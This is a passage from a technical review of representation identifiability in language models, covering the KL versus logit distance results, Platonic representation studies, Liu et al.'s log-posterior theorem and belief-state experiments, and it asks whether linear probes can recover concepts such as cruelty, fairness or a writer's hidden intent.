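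| A nurse reads to a patient | (0, 1) | −9 | 0.01% |

If the model's answers have these probabilities, the property holds for the four texts. If the model instead gives "yes" a 5% chance for the nurse, as it does for the other harmless acts, no weights can reproduce all four probabilities, although the weights above still put every act on the correct side of 50%. The definition is therefore much stricter than ordinary probing, which usually measures only accuracy, and even a probe with perfect accuracy does not show that the model has the property.

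By the "all or none" theorem, if one model has this property for the cruelty question, so does every model that makes the same predictions. When the question has two answers, this holds because w·f(s) = w·A f′(s) = (Aᵀw)·f′(s), so only the weights have to change, from w to Aᵀw.

The theorem applies only to models that share a vocabulary and make exactly the same predictions. The readout must also use only directions that affect predictions, which rules out a cruelty score in the idle third coordinate. Under the diversity condition there are no idle directions, so this last requirement is always met.

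We cannot tell from the theorem whether "all" or "none" is true of cruelty. Under the diversity condition, we can recover f(s) from the probabilities of the words that could follow s. "All" is therefore true only if the log-odds of "yes" after the question are a weighted sum, plus a constant, of log-probability ratios before the question. That depends on the predictions, and nothing in the theorem makes it likely. The definition also covers every text, including those that break off mid-sentence, where the next word may have little to do with cruelty. Under a literal reading of the definition, "none" seems more likely. An approximate version could still hold for texts that end with a complete description of an act, but the theorem does not cover approximate versions.

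The theorem also doesn't depend on what the strings mean. Marconato et al. note that their definitions apply to any strings, including random ones such as "1fv0sywi". If the answers to a nonsense question were linear in one model's embeddings, they would be linear in those of every model with the same predictions.

Models also show more regularity than these theorems guarantee. Researchers often plot embeddings and find that related pairs of words or sentences differ by parallel vectors. If two models make identical predictions, the parallels in one are guaranteed to carry over to the other only within the part of the space that affects predictions, and large differences elsewhere would hide them in the plots. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours some of the equivalent models over others.

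### Nearly identical predictions

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so the conclusion is useful in practice only if it still holds when predictions differ slightly. The usual measure of such differences is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra loss from using one model to predict next words that follow the other model's probabilities.

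Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings are far from any linear relation.

The construction shuffles the positions of the words. A small version needs only four words and two coordinates. Each row of the table gives a word and the embedding of contexts that continue with it. The word's unembedding is ten times that embedding.

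| Next word | Embedding in model A | Embedding in model B |
|---|---|---|
| kind | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| fair | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| cruel | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| unfair | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both models give the correct word a probability of 99.99%, and both have a loss of about 0.00009. The KL divergence between them is about 0.00045. Their predictions differ only for words that hardly ever occur. When the next word is "kind", for example, model A gives "fair" a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and model B gives it about 1 in 500 million.

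No linear map turns model A's embeddings into model B's. The vectors for "kind" and "cruel" are opposite in model A but at right angles in model B, and every linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite.

Linear probes can give different results on models that predict alike. In model A, the weights (1, 1) separate the words of praise from the words of blame perfectly. In model B, praise lies at the two ends of one axis and blame at the two ends of the other, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four rows correctly. Model B still has the same information, and the sum p(kind) + p(fair) − p(cruel) − p(unfair) recovers it perfectly. But someone who probed both models might conclude that only model A represents approval. As in the theorems on natural tasks, a guarantee about the predicted probabilities need not extend to f(x).

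The linear identifiability theorem fails here because its proof uses logarithms of probability ratios. Changing a probability from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 500 million barely affects the loss, but it changes the natural logarithm by about 10.

In the general construction, all unembeddings have the same length, and the two models' predictions become more alike as that length grows. When Nielsen and colleagues raised the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the models' embeddings, which is 1 if a linear map relates them perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

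They also prove a corollary: if each input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related. This does not apply directly to ordinary text, where most contexts allow several continuations, so the loss cannot approach zero. But language models can also differ on the many tokens that are implausible in a given context.

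The evidence that trained models can predict alike but represent inputs differently comes from image classifiers. Nielsen et al. trained networks with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other.

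This shows that training can shuffle classes much as the construction does. But the two models' predictions were not nearly identical, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Two dimensions also force ten classes into something like a ring, where each class has only two neighbours, while a language model has far more dimensions.

### When closeness is enough

Nielsen and colleagues then define a distance between models that, when small, does guarantee similar representations. For each token, it compares how the two models' log-probabilities vary across contexts, after rescaling them by their typical variation. It makes the same comparison across tokens for each context, then takes the largest discrepancy. Rare tokens therefore count as much as common ones. In the simulation above, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

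If the distance is at most ε, the measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates. The dissimilarity is never more than 1, so for a model with 768 coordinates the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to be informative.

The follow-up paper *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler distance, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits, centred to sum to zero in each context. A small logit distance guarantees that the embeddings are close to linearly related. Also, if a concept is linearly readable in one model, the error of the best linear readout in the other is at most a constant times the squared logit distance. The constant is large if the readout depends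 on directions in which the unembeddings barely vary.

The KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum τ. The bound is

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

Suppose there are 50,000 tokens, τ is one in a billion and the KL divergence is 0.01. The bound then allows a typical difference of almost 600 in each logit. But the logits of a model with this τ can span only about 21 in any one context, so the bound excludes nothing.

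The follow-up also tests what happens to concepts in distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The teacher learned to classify pictures of birds and to make attributes such as crest colour linearly readable from its ten-dimensional embeddings. Students that minimised the KL divergence classified the birds well, but linear probes on their embeddings identified the attributes only slightly more often than chance (about 3%). For students that minimised the absolute differences between logits, probe accuracy was within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

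This is fairly direct evidence that a model can copy another's useful predictions but not its linearly readable concepts. However, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. This weakens the explanation in terms of KL divergence, because some of the gap may come from less successful training. The teacher was also trained on attribute labels to give it these concepts, whereas a base model gets no such labels for honesty or cruelty.

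Larger networks may be more alike in both their predictions and their representations. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks, up to 20 at each width, to classify points on a plane. As layer width rose from 16 to 256, the networks' predictions became closer under the stricter distance, and their representations became more similar. This fits Roeder et al.'s findings and may explain why probes often transfer between models better than the worst-case theorems suggest. But these networks had two-dimensional embeddings and at most 18 labels, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

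### Earlier layers

Nelson and colleagues extend the theory from the final vectors to the middle layers. Suppose that training always leads to the same outputs, and consider the vectors at some earlier layer. Between two training runs, these vectors are the same up to a rigid transformation (a rotation, reflection or shift) and an error of at most

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. L measures how much the rest of the network, from that layer to the output, distorts distances.

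The theorem assumes that the rest of the network is locally bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby vectors by a factor of at most 1 + L. If L is 0, it preserves these distances exactly and the error is zero. The error grows quickly as L increases. The square root is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1.

The limit on shrinking is hard for a language model to meet. In David's story, a middle layer might still hold his secret aim at a position where the next word does not depend on it. Later layers then shrink a large difference to almost nothing, so L is very large and the theorem guarantees very little. The guarantee is weakest for the middle layers, which researchers often probe because those layers may hold information that the next word does not need.

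Nelson et al. say the main limitation of their work is that the bi-Lipschitz condition is hard to test. They give an indirect argument that common regularisation techniques push networks towards preserving distances. They also trained pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits. Pairs agreed more closely when their decoders distorted distances less, as the theorem predicts.

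They also compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The best linear map from one run's vectors to the other's left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the set of vectors, and the best rigid map left 15%. The paper calls this excellent alignment. But just matching up the coordinates left only 22%, so some of the apparent agreement appears with very little fitting. The comparison tested Roeder and colleagues' theorem about final vectors, and it does not show that the middle layers of language models agree.

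### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made the much broader claim that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, even if some learn from text and others from images. If a strong form of this "Platonic representation hypothesis" were true, models might also represent values alike, for reasons beyond identical predictions.

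Part of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. A vision model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten other pairs with the nearest picture vectors and the ten with the nearest caption vectors, then counted how many pairs were in both sets.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with far more data in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With 1,024 pairs, the two models shared 13.5% of their neighbours on average, compared with about 1% by chance. With 15 million pairs to choose from, they shared 0.8%. That is still far above chance, but an item's nearest neighbours in one model are almost always different from its nearest neighbours in the other.

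This disagreement is hard to see in a small sample. If the sample contains only two pictures of cars, each is likely to be the other's neighbour in both models. Among millions of pictures, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model may be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the sample as neighbours, so that the neighbourhood grew with the sample, the agreement stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently.

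Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many measures of similarity give higher scores to wider networks even when the representations are unrelated. Studies also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so two 12-layer models have 144 chances of a lucky match and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Gröger et al. corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times to measure the scores produced by chance. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Different models still represented the same items as neighbours, but not at similar distances.

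The two papers seem to disagree, since one finds that models don't agree at a fine-grained level and the other that they still agree locally. Koepke and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In a sample of about a thousand items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the sample, so a "local" measure still detects only broad categories.

Two models that broadly agree about values might both separate stories about cruelty from recipes and still draw the line between cruel and strict parents in different places. But this evidence mostly comes from comparing text models with image models. Koepke et al. found that agreement between models trained on the same kind of data did not collapse as the sample grew, so two language models may well agree about finer distinctions.

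Theory explains only part of this convergence. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that we should expect some convergence because many training methods minimise versions of the loss that language models use. But most of the theorems assume infinite data and training that reaches the best possible loss. They also leave out how a network is initialised and barely cover how its architecture and training algorithm affect the result. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that current identifiability theory cannot explain the practical success of self-supervised learning.

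### Agreement about the wrong concept

Suppose ten language models trained on the same text share a direction that seems to track cruelty. The direction is probably not an accident of one training run, but it may still track something other than what people mean by cruelty.

For example, the writers of the training text might usually call an act cruel only if the victim protests. A model that predicts this text well will tend to answer "no" when asked whether an act was cruel to a victim who suffered in silence. If that answer is linearly readable in one such model, it is linearly readable in every model with the same predictions. All ten models would agree, and all ten would overlook the silent victims. They would agree just as closely if the writers had used the word for silent victims too, so we cannot use their agreement to determine whether they overlook these victims, even if we add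 another ten models.

We could tell the two cases apart using examples in which the victim suffers in silence, because the two concepts differ on those examples. We could instead make an assumption about how the text was produced, as theorems on structural identifiability do.

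## When training recovers the concepts behind the text

Without some assumption about how the data arose, a model can fit the data perfectly and still represent the wrong factors. The classic proof concerns independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones in one room. If each mixture is a weighted sum of the sources, recovery works as long as at most one source has a normal distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that recovery fails if the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

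### Different factors, same data

Suppose two independent factors, a writer's kindness and honesty, each follow a standard normal distribution, and an unknown function turns each pair of values into an observation. Now rotate every pair about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, with no rotation at distance 1 and a half turn at distance 2. The pair's joint distribution is the same in every direction, so the two rotated factors are also independent and standard normal. A second function, which undoes the rotation and then applies the first function, produces the same observations from the rotated factors, so no amount of data can show which pair of factors is real.

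The choice matters for probing because a model that had learned the rotated factors would fit the data as well as any other, but no linear readout of those factors would recover kindness. A writer with kindness 1 and honesty 0 keeps those values after the rotation, while a writer with kindness 2 and honesty 0 has a value of −2 on the first rotated factor.

Other distributions don't help, because a nonlinear function can stretch any continuous factor until it is normal. Locatello and colleagues proved a related result in 2019 for disentanglement, which means representing each factor in its own coordinates. No method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the models and the data. These theorems don't apply directly to language models, because they concern continuous factors and text is discrete. But the same problem can arise, since different hidden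 factors can produce the same text.

### Assumptions that restore recovery

Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that recovery becomes possible if we also observe an auxiliary variable, such as a text's genre, that changes how the factors are distributed. The theorem requires the factors to be independent within each genre, and the genres to change their distributions in enough different ways. Suppose kindness has variance 4 and honesty variance 1 in one genre. Rotating the two factors by 45° gives them a correlation of 0.6 within that genre, so we can rule out the rotated factors. Independence seems doubtful for values, because kindness and honesty often conflict, for example in letters of reference.

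Other results concern contrastive learning, in which a model learns to recognise which two inputs are versions of the same thing. Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that this can recover the hidden factors up to a rigid transformation. As Nelson and colleagues note, the proof requires the two versions to differ in the same way in every direction of the latent space, which we cannot check without already knowing the factors. For two emails by one writer, this requirement would mean that the writer's aims vary as much as the tone.

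Von Kügelgen and colleagues, also in 2021, studied pairs of examples that always share some factors. They proved that training can isolate the shared factors as a group, up to an invertible function. If every pair consists of two emails from one writer about the same plan, this group includes both the writer's aim and the writer's dialect. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will separate the two or make either one linearly readable.

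Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, study classification, which uses the same loss as next-word prediction. They assume that each class c has a unit vector v_c, and that an example of the class has a latent unit vector z with probability proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tightly examples cluster around the class vector. A function that never maps two latent vectors to the same observation then turns z into the observation x. If there are enough class vectors and they are spread out enough, the embeddings of every model with the lowest possible loss are a linear transformation of z.

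If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives p(c|x) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z), which is a softmax model with z as the embedding and κv_c as the unembeddings. Because the process that generated the data is itself a softmax model, Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies to it, and the embeddings of any trained model that matches its predictions are linearly related to z.

Reizinger and colleagues confirmed the result on simulated data and on benchmark images with known factors. In models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, stand-ins for the factors were linearly readable. But the assumptions are hard to defend for text. One is that different latent vectors never produce the same observation. That would mean nobody can conceal an aim perfectly, and a sincere colleague could not have written David's lukewarm letter about Linda.

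### Concepts as discrete variables

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop this assumption. They also treat concepts as discrete, which probably suits language better. In their model, a configuration c gives the value of every concept, and it generates both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(c) p(x|c) p(y|c).

The concepts can influence one another in any causal pattern. But once we know the concepts c, the text so far adds no information about the next token. So c has to include everything in the text that affects the next token, such as its grammar and topic.

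Their theorem says that, under certain conditions,

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c|x)] + b,

where the square brackets stand for a list of the log-posteriors of all configurations, A is a fixed matrix and b is a constant vector. A language model would then hold a linear mixture of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader assigns to the concepts behind the text.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. For every configuration c,

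log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x, y).

The left side doesn't depend on c, so we can average the right side over configurations with any weights. Liu and colleagues use p(c|y), the probability of each configuration given only the token y. They then subtract the equation for an anchor token y₀ from the equation for another token y₁, which removes the softmax's normalising term:

(g(y₁) − g(y₀))·f(x) = Σ [p(c|y₁) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + constant − remainder.

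The remainder is the difference between the two tokens' averages of log p(c|x, y). As in Roeder and colleagues' proof, d comparisons of this kind determine an embedding with d coordinates. If the columns of L̂ are the differences between unembeddings and the rows of L are the differences in square brackets, then A = (L̂ᵀ)⁻¹L. Each row of L compares what two tokens, on their own, reveal about the concepts.

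The theorem needs L̂ to be invertible, and it needs the remainder to be negligible. Four conditions are supposed to ensure this.

| Condition | Requirement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | L̂ is invertible | The unembeddings vary in every direction |
| Near-invertibility | ε = 1 − (largest p(c given x, y)) approaches 0 | The text and the next token together almost settle the configuration |
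| Total variation | TV, half the sum of the absolute differences between p(c given y₁) and p(c given y₀), shrinks faster than 1/\|log ε\| | The tokens, taken alone, suggest nearly the same configurations |
| Coverage | log p(c given x, y₁) and log p(c given x, y₀) differ by at most δ, which approaches 0 | After the text, it hardly matters to the posterior which of the tokens comes next |

The diversity condition comes from nonlinear ICA, and Roeder and colleagues' theorem also uses it. The other conditions limit the remainder to roughly 2 × TV × |log ε| + δ.

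If the theorem holds, A fixes the direction in which the embeddings of two texts differ when the texts differ only in one yes-or-no concept. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why pairs of related words differ by parallel vectors and why linear probes and steering work.

### Visible tone and hidden intent

Liu et al. give a speaker's intent as an example of a concept that may shape a sentence without leaving an observable trace in it, and their formula applies to such concepts.

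Suppose a letter's tone is warm or cold, and its writer is sincere or scheming. Tone and intent are independent, and 20% of writers are scheming. The next word depends on tone but not on intent. Given only the word "thrilled", the probability that the letter is warm is 0.9, and given only "fine", it is 0.4. Splitting the difference of 0.5 between sincere and scheming writers in proportion to their numbers gives the weights in the table. The last two columns show the posterior for the letter alone and for the same letter after a narrator says the writer is probably scheming.

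| Configuration | Weight in L | Posterior, letter alone | Posterior, after the narrator's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, sincere | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Warm, scheming | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Cold, sincere | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Cold, scheming | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

For the letter alone, the weighted sum of the log-posteriors is

0.4 ln(0.64/0.16) + 0.1 ln(0.16/0.04) = 0.5 ln 4 ≈ 0.69.

After the narrator's remark it is

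0.4 ln(0.08/0.02) + 0.1 ln(0.72/0.18) = 0.5 ln 4 ≈ 0.69.

The probability of scheming has risen from 20% to 90%, but the sum has not changed. The same happens for every pair of tokens, because the weights for warm and cold cancel within each intent. The remainder doesn't restore intent, since the term for intent is the same for both tokens. So intent disappears from f(x) completely, even though the text has revealed it.

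A probe for intent may still appear to work if tone and intent are correlated. If half of all writers are scheming, and 80% of schemers but only 40% of sincere writers sound warm, a probe that detects only tone can identify intent correctly 70% of the time.

### More configurations than coordinates

The matrix A has one row for each coordinate of f(x) and one column for each configuration. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, there are over a million configurations, far more than the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small. A matrix with so many more columns than rows maps many lists of log-posteriors to the same embedding, so f(x) can be a linear function of the log-posteriors even if no linear function of f(x) recovers a particular concept.

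Liu and colleagues don't discuss this problem directly. Their corollary on probing covers pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, and it assumes that each text nearly determines all the concepts. The other concepts add the same amount to both probe scores within a pair, but that amount can differ between pairs. For example, a probe for honesty might score the dishonest version of one story 5 and the honest version 7, and the same versions of another story 1 and 3. Honesty adds 2 in both stories, but the dishonest version of the first scores higher than the honest version of the second, so no single threshold classifies all four texts correctly.

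The proof of the corollary derives the weights a correct linear classifier must have, but it doesn't show that such a classifier exists for varied texts. This gap matters in practice because probing experiments usually mix many contexts.

The problem is much smaller if the posteriors of different concepts are independent given the text. The log-posterior of a configuration is then a sum with one term for each concept, so 20 log-odds determine all million entries in the list. An embedding with 768 coordinates has room for those 20 numbers, but a concept that doesn't affect the next token still isn't represented.

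### Conditions that shrink the signal

The total variation condition creates another problem that the paper leaves out. The rows of A come from differences between p(c|y₁) and p(c|y₀), and the condition forces these differences towards zero as ε shrinks. Tokens therefore meet it best when they reveal almost nothing about the concepts. "Thrilled" and "fine" make a useful comparison because they suggest different tones, but that difference also makes them fit the condition badly.

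Consider tone alone, and suppose the text determines it with 99.9% certainty. Comparing "thrilled" with "fine" then gives a signal of 0.5 × ln 999, or about 3.5. If ε is 0.001, the limit on the remainder is 2 × 0.5 × 6.9 = 6.9, which is twice the signal even before we add δ. Comparing tokens that differ less doesn't improve this ratio, because the signal and the limit shrink by the same factor.

The coverage condition is even more restrictive. Together with Bayes' rule, it implies that the log-ratio between two tokens' probabilities can differ by at most 2δ between any two contexts. In the wallet example, the log-ratio of "returned" to "kept" is +1 for the clerk and −1 for the thief, so δ must be at least 1. The limit on the remainder also includes δ, and a remainder of 1 in each direction is enough to turn both scores into 0. The guarantee therefore allows the log-posterior part of the formula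 to be the same for the clerk and the thief.

Liu and colleagues' proof sums over every configuration that the anchor token allows, including ones that the text has ruled out. This makes the coverage condition harder to satisfy than the version they describe, which applies to the configurations relevant to the text.

The paper also states an exact version of the theorem for ε = 0, claiming that the remainder vanishes. But log p(c|x, y) is then minus infinity for every configuration except one, so the remainder is undefined unless the token alone also rules out all the others.

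The proof is not strong evidence that the log-posterior formula describes real models well. The formula could still do so, and a weaker set of conditions might support it.

Liu and colleagues tried to check the conditions on real models. They trained 27 probes, rescaled the probes' outputs to sum to one and used the result as a stand-in for the posterior. The total variation distances from the anchor concept ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and the estimate of ε was 0.75. They call this estimate small, but it means that the leading concept had only a quarter of the probability. The estimate was also the 5% quantile, so in about 95% of cases the leading concept had even less.

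The product TV × |log ε| was at most 0.09, but mainly because ε was so large. With ε = 0.001 and the same distances, the largest product would be 2.0. The stand-in is also questionable because it treats contrasts such as singular versus plural and English versus French as competing answers to one question.

### Simulations and word pairs

In the simulations, Liu et al. generated binary concepts that influenced one another at random, turned them into observed binary variables and trained a small network to predict a hidden observed variable from the rest. They then trained linear classifiers to recover the concepts from the network's internal vectors. With three concepts, accuracy rose as they gave the network more observed variables, as the theory predicts. The results also held for four to eight concepts with various patterns of influence. Liu et al. designed that experiment so that the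 observed variables nearly determined the concepts, so it doesn't cover concepts that have no effect on the observed variables.

The test on language models used 27 contrasts that Park and colleagues assembled in 2023, each with between 4 and 228 word pairs. Most concern grammar or translation, such as "accept" and "accepts" or the French "ami" and the German "Freund". Others link countries to capitals or masculine words to feminine ones. None concerns values. A few pairs contain evaluative words, such as "bad" and "worse", but they contrast an adjective with its comparative.

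For each contrast, the researchers computed the average difference between the vectors of the paired words and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart. They compared every average difference with every classifier's weights. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, each difference aligned well with the weights of its own classifier and much less with those of the others. This still held when they computed the differences from one half of the word pairs and trained the classifiers on the other half. They also compared the result with a baseline with shuffled labels.

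These checks support the view that many contrasts between words are linear, but they don't test the log-posterior formula very directly. This is because the difference between two groups' averages and the weights of a good linear classifier tend to point in similar directions whenever the groups are linearly separable, whatever the reason.

An appendix adds eight contrasts that come closer to values, including "good" versus "bad", "authentic" versus "fake" and "dangerous" versus "harmless". The paper reports the same qualitative pattern for these pairs, but also reports that they are noisier because it is hard to change only one concept. Even a perfect result would be evidence of knowledge about words, and wouldn't show that a model can infer what a writer considers good.

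### A counterfactual pair for fairness

The theory's pairs differ in exactly one concept, but such a pair is hard to specify for fairness. We could take "The manager split the bonus equally, although Ana did most of the work" and change "equally" to "in proportion to the work". This changes how the manager divided the money, and people disagree about which version is fairer. If we instead deleted the clause about Ana, many people would find the equal split fairer, but we would also have changed who did the work.

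If we add "This was fair" to one copy of the text and "This was unfair" to the other, both describe the same act but differ in the writer's verdict. A direction built from many such pairs would track whether the writer approves of the division.

Fairness is hard to handle in Liu and colleagues' model because it depends on other facts. If two divisions of a bonus match in every other respect, including who did the work, who needed the money and what the manager had promised, one can't be fair and the other unfair. A configuration that changed only the fairness would therefore have probability zero, and its log-posterior would be minus infinity. A concept like "plural" is much easier, because we can swap "album" for "albums" and change almost nothing else.

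Averaging over pairs about bonuses, queues, exams and trials may help, because the facts that change will differ from pair to pair and their contributions may partly cancel. Anything that usually accompanies unfairness, such as a person who complains, will remain. Somebody also has to decide which member of each pair is the fair one, so the resulting direction would at best match that person's view of fairness.

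### Beliefs that matter only for later words

A model that leaves the writer's intent out of the final vector still needs that information later, when the story reaches the scheme. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) investigated where a transformer keeps such information.

They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An ideal observer keeps a posterior over the hidden states, called a belief state, and updates it after every token:

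new belief in s′ ∝ Σ (old belief in s) × p(token, s′ | s).

The sum runs over the old states s. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For one such process, the possible belief states form a fractal. A linear regression from the 64 coordinates of the final residual stream reproduced this fractal closely, even when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the contexts, the regression mapped every context to the centre of the triangle.

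Another process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Suppose we know where a group of three begins. The first bit doesn't help us predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But once we've seen the second bit, we need the first to predict the third. For example, if the second bit is 1, the third is the opposite of the first.

In this experiment, no single layer represented the belief states well, including the final one, but a regression on the vectors of all layers together recovered them. The distances between the recovered points closely followed the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95). They followed the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

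This fits the tone calculation, and it means a probe on a single layer could miss David's aim even if the model as a whole represented it. Shai et al. cite earlier work on models of natural language in which information about tokens far ahead was most accurate in the middle layers.

A network that passes a single state from one token to the next can predict as well as possible only if that state contains everything relevant to the future. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so Shai and colleagues offer the corresponding claim about its layers only as a hypothesis. A hand-built transformer predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so the linearity in the experiments must come partly from how training works. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues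 found that intermediate vectors can form fractals that are related to an ideal observer's beliefs but differ from them.

These regressions recover probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues' theorem concerns their logarithms. The two are nearly interchangeable when the reader is unsure, because log-odds are almost linear in probability between 0.3 and 0.7. But near certainty, going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds while barely changing the probability.

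### Beliefs about several things at once

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied how a model can track more hidden states than it has coordinates. They ran five processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and gave every combination of outputs its own token. Beliefs about the combined state vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but a model that tracks the five processes separately needs only 5 × 2 = 10.

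In a transformer with 120 coordinates, 11 dimensions ended up containing 95% of the variation in its vectors. The transformer represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular parts of the space, although nothing in the data marked them as separate. Having more configurations than coordinates, as in Liu and colleagues' theorem, therefore looks like a less serious problem, at least when beliefs about different concepts are independent.

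Beliefs about a writer's different motives are often linked. If a compliment could come from either affection or ambition, learning that the writer is ambitious gives less reason to infer affection. The 2026 experiments created such links by replacing some tokens with random ones. The transformers still learned the separate representation early in training, and with heavier noise they later added dimensions to capture the links. But each process's belief state corresponded exactly to its next output, so these experiments don't show what happens to information that matters only later.

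*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two simple agents that respond to each other, which is closer to a story about David and Linda. Each agent is an automaton with a hidden memory, and its output becomes the other's input. A transformer trained on their joint behaviour represented beliefs about each agent's memory in its final layer, and linear probes recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. The intervention did not work well for some other processes.

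The result shows that a model can keep separate, usable beliefs about two interacting agents. However, the hidden memories are not goals, and "agent" has a very broad meaning here. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that two agents in a feedback loop could have produced any joint sequence, so being able to describe a text this way is no evidence about whether two agents wrote it.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) ran the test on text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents and steered it at each token along one of eight unrelated directions. Jerpelea ordered the directions in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the steering switched to one of the two neighbouring directions. Because the steering followed known rules, Jerpelea could calculate the ideal posterior over the eight directions at every token.

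A new model with 110 million parameters, trained only on these documents, partly tracked this posterior, with an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. A linear readout identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. A model trained on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven did nearly as well on the ring documents, with an R² of 0.41. So most of the first model's success came from recognising the directions in the text, and only a little from learning how they followed one another.

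Nearly every token carried some evidence about the planted variable, so it is quite a good analogue of a mood or a style, which influences many words slightly, but a poor analogue of a concealed aim.

For models trained on real text, the evidence is still thin. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, as belief states would. It found 13 candidates, and 5 passed at least one test of whether position within the shape added predictive information beyond that in the individual features. The paper calls this preliminary evidence.

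Even clear evidence of belief states would not show what the states are. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and they expect a transformer to learn beliefs over the states of the smallest one. That model would not need separate states for a sincere colleague and a schemer whose plan never shows in any text.

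## Why some concepts become linear and others do not

Most researchers who train linear probes rely on the broader linear representation hypothesis instead of first checking a theorem's conditions. In the version that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of internal vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

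Smith (2024) distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and researchers have found several. The weak form is almost impossible to refute because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't rule out that other features are linear.

Lee and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should limit a claim about linearity to one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset, and should specify whether the model uses the feature or whether the feature is merely readable. "A linear readout of layer 15 of this model identifies the honest statements in this dataset with an error below 10%" meets this standard, while "Language models represent honesty linearly" does not. The choice of dataset can change the result considerably. GloVe, an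 older method that gives every word one fixed vector, solved 75% of the word analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

According to the survey, the main proofs of linearity apply only to the last layer, as do the identifiability theorems, but probing and steering often work best in the middle layers. In one study of traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Lee et al. call this mismatch an open problem.

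### Reading and steering directions

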